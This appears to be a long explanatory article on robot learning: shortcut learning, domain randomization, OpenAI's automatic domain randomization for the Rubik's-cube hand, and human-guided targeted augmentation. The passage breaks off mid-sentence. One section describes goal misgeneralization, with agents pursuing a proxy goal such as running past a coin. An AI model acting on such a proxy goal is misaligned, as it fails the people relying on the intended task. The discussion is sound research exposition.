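# Randomizing every nuisance factor versus varying only diagnosed ones in robot learning

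## Nuisance factors and the two ways of varying them

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's controller from data or practice instead of writing its rules by hand. The trained controller is a *policy*, a function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. A *visuomotor* policy takes camera images as its input. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that hand-written controllers are hard to build because someone has to work out how to extract useful features from rich sensor data, and then how to turn those features into motor commands. Training produces both together, but the drawback is that nobody chooses which features the policy depends on.

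Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a case that illustrates most of the problem. A user buys a factory-trained robot and tells it to fetch a mug, and the robot crashes. It had been trained on ceramic and metal mugs, and this user's mug is glass. The failure puzzles the user, because a glass mug of familiar size and shape needs no new way of grasping. The factory could have guarded against it by training on mugs of every material and colour, under every kind of light, on every kind of table. Alternatively, someone could find out that the glass caused the failure and train the robot on glass mugs.

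### How a robot learns to fetch a mug

In *imitation learning* the robot copies demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task, and the recording pairs each observation with the action the person took. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as an ordinary regression problem. Training looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise

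Σᵢ L(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where oᵢ is a recorded observation, aᵢ the demonstrator's action, and L a measure of how far the policy's action lies from it. Nothing in this sum refers to mugs. Any feature of the image that helps to predict aᵢ lowers the loss, whether or not the demonstrator paid it any attention.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces the demonstrations with a reward. The robot tries actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer might reward the mug robot each time a mug reaches the user's hand. Training takes a great many attempts, and the early ones are clumsy, so most of it happens in simulation.

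Either way, training fits the policy to the situations that training contained. *Distribution shift* occurs when the situations met in use follow a different pattern. The policy itself causes some of the shift when a small error carries the arm to a position no demonstrator visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. The rest comes from differences in the world, such as a glass mug or a new lamp, which varied training conditions are meant to deal with. Each kind of shift can worsen the other, since an arm that misjudges a glass mug soon ends up in an unfamiliar position.

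Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* that the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, with prompt engineering alone, solved nearly all of the tasks they selected from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated manipulation benchmark. But they also list different lighting, a slightly moved camera and an added or missing object among the things that make an otherwise capable policy fall short on site.

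### Features that merely went along with success

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule works very well on the recordings but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking and comes on too late to prompt it. When the dashboard is masked out, the same network trained on the same drives learns to respond to pedestrians.

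The mug robot may have gone wrong in a similar way. One rule might be to close the gripper around a vessel with a handle, and another to close it around an opaque object of about the right width. Both rules work for ceramic and metal mugs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case as two parameter settings that do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. The biases often favour the wrong rule. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) notes that a background texture can be easier to learn than an object's geometry and pose, even when geometry and pose better predict the right action.

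In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) treat an observation x as the result of many factors. They split these factors into a group u, which causally influences the correct action y, and a group v, which does not, so that p(y|x) = p(y|u). *Shortcut learning* occurs when the learned policy depends on v anyway. This can happen when u and v are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u,v) ≠ p(u)p(v).

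A small calculation based on their work shows how the way people collect data creates that dependence. Say the factory records demonstrations at two stations, in equal numbers. At one, the mug stands on the left of a wooden table; at the other, on the right of a steel table. The table surface (v) gives away the station, and the station gives away the mug's position (u). Xing and colleagues measure the link by normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 (neither tells anything about the other) to 1 (each fixes the other). For two collections that share no values of u or v, and in which u and v vary independently inside each collection, it equals

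4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety, in bits of entropy, of u and of v within each collection. With one position and one surface per station, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With two equally likely positions and two equally likely surfaces at each station, C is 4 and the link falls to one half. More variety at each station pushes it further towards zero, and letting the stations share surfaces and positions weakens it too. Another thousand demonstrations of the old kind would leave C where it was, which is why *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) holds that more data reduces the problem only when it brings in the relevant variation.

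### When a shortcut looks like a wrong goal

A policy that depends on a shortcut can fail by carrying out a coherent but wrong action. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies, all trained on a pooled dataset of more than a million robot episodes, to put a spoon on a towel. The robots instead picked up a coke can, a task from a different part of the pool. In a bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the robot should pull a book out vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, white backgrounds had mostly appeared with the horizontal pull. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the upper book fell.

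Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this pattern in video games. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it usually went to the gem. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a policy keeps its abilities in new conditions but earns little of the intended reward R, and acts as though it were optimizing some other reward R′ that agreed with R in training.

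This is the same spurious correlation as before, described in terms of behaviour. Shah and colleagues extend the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system, including imitation learning. Their definition requires that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other task. The model need not represent a goal internally or desire anything. The crash with the glass mug is therefore probably a failure of capability. The definition would apply if the robot had smoothly brought the user a ceramic vase instead.

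The coin game also bears on the choice between the two remedies. Its levels were generated procedurally, so the agent trained on many different layouts and learned to run and jump almost anywhere. This variety did not separate the coin from the right-hand wall, because the coin's position never changed.

### Which factors are a nuisance

A *factor* is an aspect of the environment that can vary. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) studies lighting, distractor objects, background, table texture and camera pose on a real robot, and adds table position and height in simulation. Physical properties such as mass, friction and motor delay are factors too.

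A *nuisance factor* may change the images or the physics, but it does not change what counts as doing the task. Lighting and friction are nuisance factors when the task is to deliver a mug, because neither changes what counts as delivering it. A feature is *task-irrelevant* if changing it should leave the desired behaviour unchanged for a given user and task, and *task-relevant* otherwise. Not every nuisance factor is task-irrelevant. Friction and table height can be task-relevant nuisances, because a slippery mug may need a firmer grip and a higher table needs a higher reach.

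Whether a factor is a nuisance also depends on the user. Peng and colleagues point out that someone might consider the glass vessel a cup, not a mug. Material is then part of what that person means by "my mug", and the robot should leave the glass one alone. They distinguish a *state shift*, where the scene differs from training, from a *reward shift*, where the user wants something other than what the designers trained for. The designers cannot tell in advance which kind of shift a glass mug will cause.

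### Varying the simulator and varying the recordings

Domain randomization began as an answer to the *reality gap*, the mismatch between a simulator and the physical world. Engineers had mostly tried to close the gap by making simulators more faithful. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, went the other way and made the simulator wildly variable, in the hope that reality would then look to the model like "just another variation". They were training an object detector, a component on the way to a full policy, which takes one camera image and returns the coordinates of an object on a table. For every training image they drew afresh:

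- the texture of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, each a flat random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern;
- the number of lights, with their positions, directions and shininess;
- the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 centimetres, its angle by up to 0.1 radians and its field of view by up to 5 per cent;
- between 0 and 10 distractor objects, the positions of everything on the table, and the noise added to the image.

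The simulated scenes did not have to look realistic. The simulator drew textures independently of the object's position, so the detector could not use colour to infer position. In the notation above, p(u,v) = p(u)p(v) by construction for those factors. The detector had to identify the object by its size and shape alone.

Tobin and colleagues credit earlier work by Sadeghi and Levine, who flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained in simulated scenes of varied texture. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. In reinforcement learning, the method changes the objective. Training maximises the average of J(θ, ξ) over simulator settings ξ drawn from a distribution p(ξ), where J(θ, ξ) is the return that policy θ earns under those settings.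 *Broad randomization* includes in ξ every factor the designers can control, without first asking which ones matter. Tobin and colleagues did not go that far, since they kept the table's height fixed. A later variant, automatic domain randomization, also adjusts the ranges during training.

Designers who have recordings but no simulator can vary the recordings. *Data augmentation* of demonstrations alters the images and keeps the actions: each pair (oₜ, aₜ) yields a new pair (õₜ, aₜ). For example, a generative image model might repaint a ceramic mug as glass while the recorded arm motion stays unchanged. *Augmentron* (2026) sets out the practical requirements, which are stricter than those for editing a single photograph. The edit must preserve the robot and the task objects, stay consistent over time, and agree across several cameras, including one that moves with the wrist. Reusing aₜ is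 valid only if the altered feature is irrelevant to the task; otherwise the new example teaches the wrong action.

Both techniques can be used to randomize every factor or to vary only selected ones. *ReShoot* (2026) applies domain randomization to recorded demonstrations, using a generative model instead of a renderer, and a simulator can vary a single factor. The dispute is over who or what selects the factors. *Targeted augmentation* varies only those that a *diagnosis* has identified as the cause of failure. The diagnosis may come from measuring the policy or from asking a person, as in the framework that Peng and colleagues illustrate with the mug.

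### The choice and how to judge it

Robot data is slow to collect. He and Xu (2026) report in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that the roughly 130,000 demonstrations behind Google's RT-1 policy took 13 robots and 17 months. With unlimited resources, one would vary every factor and also diagnose whatever went wrong. Because data, computing and human time are limited, researchers have to choose between varying every factor they can and varying only those that a diagnosis has identified.

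Randomizing every nuisance factor doesn't require knowing why the robot fails. A robot that fails on a glass mug may next fail under a different lamp, and a policy trained under many lamps is already prepared for that. But the policy has to find one way of acting that works across all the combinations, many of which will never occur in a real kitchen. Varying only diagnosed factors puts each new example where the robot actually failed, but it relies on the diagnosis being right and doesn't prepare the policy for factors nobody has examined. Supporters of the two approaches disagree less than this contrast suggests. Muratore and colleagues, whose review of domain randomization is written largely from the perspective of people who work on it, recommend identifying the essential parameters first and starting with a small set.

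Any comparison has to begin with the resources each method uses. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) lists time, data, computation, energy and human effort. A method can use little of one and a lot of another. For example, randomizing colours in a simulator uses computation, while a diagnosis may take a person an afternoon. Ease of learning is a separate criterion, which covers how much experience training needs before the policy becomes competent, whether it becomes competent at all, and how well it still performs under *nominal conditions*, those in which the original data were gathered. A robot first trained on ceramic, for instance, may learn to handle glass but get worse at handling ceramic.

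*Out-of-distribution success* is the success rate in conditions outside those seen in training. For *sim-to-real transfer*, where a physical robot runs a policy trained in simulation, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) also defines a performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the absolute difference between policy π's performance in simulation and on the robot. A small gap doesn't prove that a policy is good, because a policy that drops every mug in both places has a gap of zero, so the success rate must be reported too. Which conditions count as out-of-distribution depends on the policy. Glass, for example, is outside the training conditions of the factory's policy but not those of a policy augmented with glass. A fair test therefore runs both policies on the same conditions and scores the diagnosed factor separately from factors absent from both policies'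 training.

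## Automatic domain randomization and the Dactyl robot hand

The best-known use of broad randomization is a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube. In 2018 OpenAI trained a system named Dactyl to turn a block in the fingers of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a humanoid hand with 20 actuated joints. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same type of hand to solve the cube. They again trained entirely in simulation but replaced hand-picked randomization ranges with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which uses repeated tests during training to set how widely each parameter varies.

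The system uses two neural networks to manipulate the cube. A vision network estimates the cube's position and orientation using images from three cameras. The policy takes these estimates, along with fingertip positions from a motion-capture system, and outputs joint movements. Because the two networks train separately, visual randomization applies to the vision network and physical randomization to the policy. A standard software solver determines which faces to turn, so the policy only has to carry out the moves one at a time. Each move is a quarter-turn of the top face or a flip of the whole cube.

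### Fixed ranges

In ordinary domain randomization, designers choose a lower and an upper limit for every simulator parameter and keep them fixed throughout training. The list of limits, φ, defines a distribution P_φ, from which the parameters of each simulated environment, λ = (λ₁, …, λ_d), are drawn. If the limits on friction are too narrow, they may exclude the real hand's friction, but if they are too wide, the policy may never master the task. In 2018 OpenAI's team found workable limits by going back and forth between the simulator and the robot for months. Akkaya and colleagues note that such tuning becomes harder and less intuitive as the number of parameters grows.

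### How ADR widens the ranges

ADR lets the limits move during training. For the policy, training starts in a single environment whose parameters match measurements of the physical robot, so every range has zero width. For the vision network, it starts with no visual variation at all. From then on, each policy-training episode has an even chance of being ordinary practice, with all parameters drawn from their current ranges, or a test at the edge of one range. The tests work as follows:

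1. The algorithm picks one parameter at random, picks the upper or lower limit of its range, and fixes the parameter there. It draws all the other parameters as usual.
2. The policy runs in that environment. The score is the number of goals it reaches before it drops the object, runs out of time or gets to 50.
3. When 240 scores have accumulated for that limit, the algorithm averages them and empties the list.
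4. If the average is 20 or more, the limit moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the limit moves inward by 0.02. Otherwise it stays put.

Each update changes the range of cube sizes only slightly. The simulator multiplies the cube's default width, 57 millimetres, by e^(0.15λ). Suppose the upper limit on λ is 0.50, which gives a cube 61.4 millimetres wide. The policy attempts 240 episodes with a cube of that size, while friction, gravity and the other parameters vary, and averages 23 goals. Since 23 is above 20, the limit rises to 0.52, and the largest cube in training grows to 61.6 millimetres. An average of 14 would have left the limit unchanged, and an average of 8 would have lowered it to 0.48. Moving one limit from 0 to 1 takes at least 50 updates, or 12,000 test episodes. By the end of training, the simulated cubes ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres and gravity from 6 to 14 metres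 per second squared.

ADR's tests at the limits of each range resemble a diagnosis, since they measure which parameters the policy handles badly. But unlike targeted augmentation, ADR adds variation where the policy succeeds and removes it where the policy fails. The tests also run entirely in the simulator, so they can't identify what causes failures on the real robot. ADR chooses only the ranges, so designers still have to decide which parameters to include.

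To track how broad the training has become, Akkaya and colleagues compute an entropy. Each parameter has a uniform distribution and varies independently of the others, so the overall distribution is a product:

P_φ(λ) = ∏ᵢ U(φᵢᴸ, φᵢᴴ),

where φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lower and upper limits on parameter i. The entropy is then the mean logarithm of the range widths,

H(P_φ) = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

in nats per dimension (a nat is the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm). If every range has width 1, H is 0, and narrower ranges make it negative. Taking e to the power H recovers a typical width, the geometric mean. These widths are in ADR's own units, which have different physical effects for different parameters. Raising λ from 0 to 1 makes the cube 16 per cent larger but multiplies its sliding friction by 2.7. Entropy therefore measures how far the ranges have spread, which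 is only loosely related to how hard the environments are.

### What OpenAI randomized

The parameters under ADR's control fell into five groups:

- the physics of the hand and object, including size, mass, friction, damping, tendon stiffness, motor force and gravity;
- effects the simulator did not model by itself, such as the delay between a command and the movement, slack in the motors and irregular time steps;
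- noise in the policy's observations, some of it constant through an episode and some of it new at every step;
- disturbances from randomly generated neural networks;
- the rendered images, through camera position and field of view, the number, distance and brightness of lights, the colour and gloss of surfaces, and the contrast, hue and grain of the finished picture.

The random networks were an attempt to cover physical effects that nobody had modelled, which ADR has no parameter for. At the start of each episode the software creates a small network with random weights. The network takes the fingertip positions and the state of the cube as input, and the simulator blends its output with the policy's command:

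a = (1 − α) a_policy + α a_random.

ADR sets the range of α. The same method produces random pushes and twists on the object. Unlike plain noise, these disturbances depend on what the hand is doing at the time. Akkaya and colleagues also tried training adversarial networks to make the policy fail, and were surprised to find that untrained networks gave better transfer between simulated environments. They suggest this is because random networks disturb the policy in more varied ways, even though a trained adversary is stronger.

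### Turning a real block

To measure transfer to the physical hand, Akkaya and colleagues went back to the simpler block task. The hand must turn a block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, and then a new target appears. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets in a row. They ran each policy for 10 trials on the robot and 500 in simulation. The simulated trials used the manually chosen ranges from 2018 for every policy.

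| Policy | Training time | Entropy (nats per dimension) | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, robot (± standard error) | Median, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original trials | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 ± 5.4 | 13.0 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 ± 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Manual ranges, newly trained | 13.78 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 1.0 |
| ADR Small | 0.64 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 0.5 |
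| ADR Medium | 4.37 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 2.0 |
| ADR Large | 13.76 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 ± 3.6 | 11.5 |
| ADR XL | long-running | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR XXL | long-running | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 ± 6.4 | 42.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the newly trained manual policy and ADR Large, because they had the same architecture, settings and training time. In simulation the manual policy did slightly better, though it was tested on the ranges it had trained on. On the robot it averaged 2.7 successes, against 13.3 for ADR Large. The difference of 10.6 has a standard error of about 3.8, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain it, even with only ten trials per policy. But ten trials of one trained policy can't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated with another random seed.

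ADR XXL did far better still, with four of its ten trials reaching the cap of 50. The entropies indicate how much broader its training was. To estimate the entropy for the manual policy, Akkaya and colleagues froze the policy and ran ADR until the ranges stopped changing, which gave an upper bound of −0.348. The difference from ADR XXL is 0.393 − (−0.348) = 0.741, and e^0.741 is about 2.1, so ADR XXL's ranges were at least 2.1 times as wide as the manual policy's for a typical parameter. The same calculation for ADR Large gives a factor of at least 1.6.

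Among the ADR policies in the table, those with more entropy also trained for longer, so entropy alone may not explain their greater success. Small, Medium and Large are snapshots of a single training run, so the later ones had both wider ranges and more practice. XL and XXL trained for even longer, and on more computers. Only the comparison between the manual policy and ADR Large holds training time fixed.

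The manual policy was also a weak baseline. OpenAI changed both the physical hand and the simulator between 2018 and 2019 but didn't retune the manual ranges to match. The 2018 policy fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 when the team reran it on the new setup. Its original score, from when the ranges suited the hardware, is higher than ADR Large's 13.3. So the equal-time comparison shows that ADR can spare engineers months of retuning whenever the hardware changes, but it doesn't prove that automatic ranges beat well-tuned manual ones.

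### Recognizing the cube in real images

Randomized rendering made an even larger difference to the vision network. With manual randomization, its estimates of the cube's orientation in real images were off by 7.81° on average. Without randomization, the error was 128.83°, which is no better than guessing, since a random orientation would be off by about 126°. Position error also rose, from 6.47 to 69.40 millimetres. In simulation, however, the unrandomized network estimated orientation better than the randomized one, with an error of 3.95° against 6.52°. Akkaya and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each version.

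Choosing the ranges automatically improved the vision models only slightly over choosing them by hand. After about the same training time, the largest ADR vision model had an orientation error of 7.48° on real images, a third of a degree lower than the manual version. For the block, the error fell from 5.19° to 5.09°. Most of the benefit came from varying the images at all, and automatic ranges mainly saved the work of setting them manually.

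### Solving the Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues tested the hand on one fixed scramble of the cube, which takes 43 successful moves (26 quarter-turns and 17 flips). Each trial started with a solved cube that the hand had to scramble, which is as difficult as solving it and easier to set up correctly. They counted 43 moves as a full success and 22 as a half success. In most trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position and orientation.

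| Policy | Source of face angles | Entropy | Mean successes (10 trials) | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | sensors in cube | at most −0.569 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | sensors in cube | −0.084 | 3.8 ± 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR XL, months | sensors in cube | 0.467 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR XXL, months | sensors in cube | 0.479 | 26.8 ± 4.9 | 60% | 20% |
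| ADR XXL, months | cameras | 0.479 | 12.8 ± 3.4 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full sequence in two trials out of ten. The scramble was about as hard as possible, since no position of the cube needs more than 26 quarter-turns to solve. When the face angles also had to come from the cameras, the same policy never completed the sequence.

These results are less favourable to ADR than the block results. At equal training time, ADR's ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide as the manual policy's, the same factor as in the block task, but both policies failed every trial. Performance jumped after months of further training. Entropy can't explain the gap between XL and XXL either, because their typical range widths differ by only about one per cent. Longer training, or chance across ten trials, is a better explanation.

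Akkaya and colleagues also tested the policy under conditions they had not simulated. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still performed several turns and flips each time. They did not measure a success rate, so these tests show that the policy can succeed outside its training distribution, but not how often.

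The team also did a good deal of ordinary diagnosis. They compared joint positions on the real and simulated hands and found that the simulator bent the two outer joints of each finger together, but on the real hand one bends before the other. They added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and recalibrated the joint parameters. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 turns on the robot, and one trained in the corrected simulator averaged 14.3. Each policy had only ten trials, and the results varied widely, but correcting the measured error appears to have roughly tripled performance. ADR then started from the corrected model.

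### Adapting while the hand is running

Akkaya and colleagues propose that a policy with memory, trained on thousands of different environments, learns to adapt to each one instead of settling on one cautious way of acting that suits them all. Their policy is a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries an internal state from each time step to the next. Because the network has limited capacity, it can't memorize a separate solution for every environment. Training should therefore favour a general procedure, in which the policy uses its first few seconds to identify how this particular hand and cube behave and then adjusts. They call this *emergent meta-learning*. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so all the adaptation happens in its internal state. If this hypothesis is right, the training environments should be as diverse as possible, even if many are unlike any real robot.

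*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tested whether the policy adapts to its environment during a trial, using 10,000 simulated trials, each a long series of cube flips. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips took about 4 seconds. The policy was most likely to fail early in a trial. The timings include only trials that lasted all 50 flips, because hard environments would otherwise have dropped out of the later averages and made the later flips look faster.

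Some of the early slowness came from the cube's random starting position, so they also interfered partway through:

- When they erased the policy's internal state, the next flip took longer, although the cube was already well placed in the hand. Times then recovered.
- When they suddenly changed the physics and left the internal state intact, flips slowed down and the policy also failed more often, perhaps because it was still acting on what it had inferred about the old physics.
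- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never did as well as with an intact hand, or quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

In another test, the researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was at chance level at the start of a trial but passed 80 per cent within seconds, although nobody had trained the policy to record cube size. Accuracy for the cube's mass stayed at 50 to 60 per cent, possibly because mass matters less than size for turning the faces. In the block task, the researchers repeated the size test on policies trained with different amounts of randomization. Accuracy after 4.8 seconds rose from 68 per cent for ADR Small to 83 per cent for ADR XL.

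Together these tests are good evidence that the policy adapts. They are weaker evidence that diverse training causes the adaptation, because the policies with more diverse training had also trained for longer. All the tests were run in simulation. The only evidence from the real hand is an informal observation that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial. That is consistent with adaptation, but it doesn't establish how much of the transfer to the robot depends on it.

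### DeXtreme and the second test of ADR

OpenAI tested ADR in one laboratory with one hand, which left open whether it works elsewhere. In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) tried it at NVIDIA on a different robot, the four-fingered Allegro Hand, with its wrist locked. They used a different physics simulator and three ordinary cameras, without motion capture. Their block task allowed any target orientation, whereas OpenAI's targets always had one face pointing straight up.

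Their version of ADR follows the same logic with different settings. It reserves 40 per cent of the simulated environments for testing the limits of the ranges. It averages 256 results at a time, widening a range if the average is above 20 successes and narrowing it if the average is below 5. Each parameter has its own step size, which takes more tuning but makes training more stable. The ranges start from calibration or the designers' best guesses instead of a single environment. Each of the eight graphics processors keeps its own set of ranges.

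Some of the final ranges are far wider than the starting guesses. The multiplier on the block's friction began between 0.3 and 0.9 and ended between 0.01 and 1.60, so some training blocks were almost frictionless. The chance of a late update on the block's position was at most 5 per cent at the start and as high as 47 per cent by the end. The ranges for mass and size stayed fixed because the simulator could not change them during a run.

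Handa and colleagues ran each policy in three sets of ten real trials on different days, to see whether changes in temperature, lighting or wear affected the outcome. The daily averages were 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes in a row with ADR, and 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0 with manual ranges. A few very long runs, including one of 112, raised the ADR averages. The medians across all thirty trials for each policy were 17 and 10, a smaller but still clear advantage for ADR. The manual policy tended to get the block stuck in certain positions, and the ADR policy could work it free.

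This comparison is better evidence than OpenAI's in one respect, because its manual ranges had been tuned for the hardware in use. But the ADR policy trained for 60 hours and the manual one for 34, so part of the gap may come from extra practice. The scores can only be roughly compared with OpenAI's because the hands were different. If runs are capped at 50, as OpenAI's were, the second day's average becomes 23.1. That is above the 15.2 of OpenAI's camera-based policy from 2018 and below the 32.0 of ADR XXL, which according to Handa and colleagues located the block with motion-capture markers.

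The NVIDIA team also reported problems with ADR. ADR widens each range separately and ignores how parameters interact, so the final ranges can depend on the order in which they grew. A policy may become very robust to one parameter at the expense of another. Policies trained with identical randomization but different random seeds performed similarly in simulation but quite differently on the robot. Handa and colleagues suspect that many policies do equally well in the simulator but only some of them also work well on the real hand. The same ambiguity underlies shortcut learning, and in their experience even extreme randomization did not remove it.

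Two of their fixes were targeted. On the real robot, the estimate of the block's position sometimes jumped when fingers hid the block, so during training they occasionally replaced the position with a random one. They also recorded the real hand-and-block configurations in which the vision network was unreliable, recreated them in the simulator, and rendered many more images around each with varied lighting. In both cases they chose what to vary next based on a failure on the robot, while ADR continued to widen its general list of ranges.

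### ADR in the systems of 2026

Some newer systems now use ADR mainly to raise the difficulty in stages. *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains complete arms with multi-fingered hands to pick up, turn and insert objects. Its ADR has 50 levels with endpoints chosen in advance, and training moves up a level whenever the success rate passes 40 per cent. Gravity starts at zero and reaches its normal value at the top level, while the controller's damping doubles and the reward requires more precision. For inserting a peg, the levels also move the goal, first along the path to the hole and then down into it. The top level is the task as the designers specified it, whereas OpenAI's ranges could keep growing up to a distant cap.

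This system still uses broad variation in a later stage of training, in which a camera-based policy learns to imitate one with full access to the simulator's state. That stage heavily randomizes physics, lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and sensor noise. On real robots, the camera-based policies inserted a star-shaped peg in 5 of 10 trials and a harder asymmetric one in 3 of 10, and placed a plate in a rack in 6 of 10. On a second robot, adding touch sensors to the fingertips raised success with the asymmetric peg from 3 in 10 to 8 in 10. Without them, the hand often reopened after grasping, apparently because the policy could not detect whether it had made contact. The remedy was better sensing, because visual variation cannot supply touch information. Lee and colleagues did not compare ADR with fixed ranges, so these results don't measure what ADR contributed.

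ADR can also stand for *active* domain randomization, which learns to pick informative settings within ranges that someone has fixed beforehand. *DexSim2Real* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports an average real-world success rate of 54.2 per cent for a baseline labelled ADR, against 45.2 per cent for ordinary domain randomization and 78.2 per cent for its own method. The work it cites for that baseline is active domain randomization, so these figures do not test OpenAI's algorithm.

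Other researchers now get dexterous behaviour without ADR. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) measure the friction, inertia and delay of the real robot's motors and randomize modestly around those values. Most of the variety in training comes from the starting states. Some episodes begin with the gripper far from the object, others with the object in its grasp or nearly in place, so the policy practises every stage of the task from the outset. They still vary lighting, background and appearance widely in the images for the final camera-based policy.

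On a real arm with a simple two-fingered gripper, this policy inserted a peg in 85 per cent of trials, screwed in a table leg in 56 per cent and fitted a drawer in 15 per cent. In simulation, it had fitted the drawer 84 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they randomize the physics less than other sim-to-real projects do. They expect further difficulties with policies that must adapt to a wide range of operating conditions, which is the problem OpenAI designed ADR to solve.

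## Asking a person which features are irrelevant

ADR's simulated tests can't show why a robot failed in a user's kitchen, but the user saw the failure and knows what the robot was supposed to do. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (DFA), by Peng and colleagues, builds a method around that user. Software can search for the feature that made the policy fail by running the policy on altered images, but only the user can say whether that feature should have mattered, because the answer depends on what the user wants.

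### People's guesses about why a robot failed

Letting the user answer both questions would be simpler, but in a pilot by Peng and colleagues, none of the five participants did better than chance at identifying which features mattered. The pilot used VIMA, a simulated robot arm that picks up objects and places them on a table. Each person saw five randomly chosen tasks and selected the relevant features from a list of shapes and colours, without an explanation of the robot's behaviour.

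In interviews afterwards, two of the five said that they had selected too many features. For a task like "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", where only the two shapes matter, they had also selected the colours because they couldn't tell how the robot would use them. The other three had selected too few. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they chose the colour of the target but left out its shape, because the target in front of them was a pan and it did not occur to them that the robot might later encounter a blue bowl.

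If a person names too many features as relevant, the software has fewer features to vary, so the robot learns less from each demonstration. If the person names too few, the software varies a feature that is relevant.

Five people are too few to say which error is more common, but there is good reason to expect both. A policy can fail because of a feature that no person would think of. If the arm hits the coffee table on its way to a glass mug, an onlooker will probably suspect the table. In *How to Talk Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Peng says the method aims to spare users from explaining exactly what the problem is.

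### From one failure to new training data

DFA starts with a trained policy and a scene the policy has not met before. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The software edits the image of the scene and runs the policy on each edited version. It looks for the smallest change that makes the policy act as the user did.
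4. The user sees the failed attempt and the successful one, along with the name of the feature that differs, and says whether that feature should matter for the task.
5. If it should not, the software copies the demonstration once for every value the feature can take, changing the images and keeping the actions. It then fine-tunes the policy on the original and the copies by imitation learning. If the feature does matter, the software makes no copies.

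The cycle repeats as long as the user reports failure. The successful attempt in step 4 is a *counterfactual demonstration*, a run of the same policy in a scene that differs from the real one in a specific way. The user has to demonstrate the task because the robot failed in the real scene, so the software has no other example of correct behaviour there to compare with.

Peng and colleagues call the features in step 3 *concepts*. Each concept belongs to an object (the colour of the mug, the shape of the bowl) and takes one of a fixed set of values. Φ(s) is the list of all the concept values in scene s. Let s₀′ be the scene where the robot failed and s₀ᶜᶠ an edited version of it. The search then looks for the edit Δφ that changes the fewest concepts, provided that the policy's action in the edited scene stays within a tolerance ε of the user's action at every time step:

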